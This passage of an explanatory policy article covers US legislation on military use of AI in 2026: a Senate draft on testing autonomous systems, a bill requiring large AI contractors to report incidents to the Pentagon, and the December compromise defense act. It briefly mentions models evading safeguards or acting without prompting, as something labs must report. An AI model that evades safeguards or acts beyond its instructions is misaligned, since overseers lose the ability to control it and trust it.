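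Enforcement could weaken even without a repeal. The committee gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that autonomous systems work against a real adversary, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. If the office had too few testers, the requirement would stay in the law but lose much of its effect, which is close to what Thelen and others call drift.

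The draft does least on surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other limit. If Congress goes no further, the main protection against using frontier models to analyze purchased data about Americans will still be a clause in OpenAI's contract.

### The October bill on large AI contractors

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would require labs to report to the Pentagon and give the defense secretary 180 days to write the reporting rules, which would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent. The 2025 awards set a ceiling but did not guarantee any spending, so whether the bill covers them might depend on whether a deal's worth means its ceiling or the amount spent.

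Companies would have to disclose who can reach their model weights, any sabotage or theft, and cases in which a model has evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to confirm every 90 days that the information is still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior in a model.

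Like the designation, the bill treats the lab as a possible source of danger, but it would have the government inspect the lab rather than exclude it. If such rules had existed in February, the Pentagon could have checked its suspicions about Anthropic, and it would have had more trouble arguing that it had no milder option. Gillibrand said the military was adopting powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", but this bill would leave the contract terms alone and give the company a new duty to the government. A later secretary could rewrite the reporting rules but could not abolish the duty without Congress.

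### The compromise defense act of December 2026

The Senate committee's draft could become law only if it survived negotiations with the House. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to put strong limits in the final act. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December.

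Its titles on procurement and on research and testing include several sections on autonomous systems. Section 226 sets requirements for autonomy in unmanned surface vessels. Section 234 creates a pilot program on data security for AI systems, and Section 241 calls for a plan and report on drone-centered reconnaissance units and autonomous capabilities. No section heading in those two titles mentions nuclear launch decisions, reports from AI contractors or human judgment over the use of force.

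The absence of the Senate's framework from the research and testing title is at most weak evidence that the negotiators dropped it. Congress spreads AI provisions across several parts of its defense acts, including the titles on general provisions and cyberspace, so the framework may appear elsewhere in the text.

Two other sections could produce shared standards that last the way the internet's protocols did. Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous defenses against small drones, and Section 155 concerns an interoperability framework for certain small drones. Both concern equipment, not the terms on which labs supply models.

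The House and Senate still had to pass the compromise, and the President had to sign it. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so supporters of a failed provision can try again the next year, and opponents of an enacted one can try to amend it, though amending it takes a majority in both chambers.
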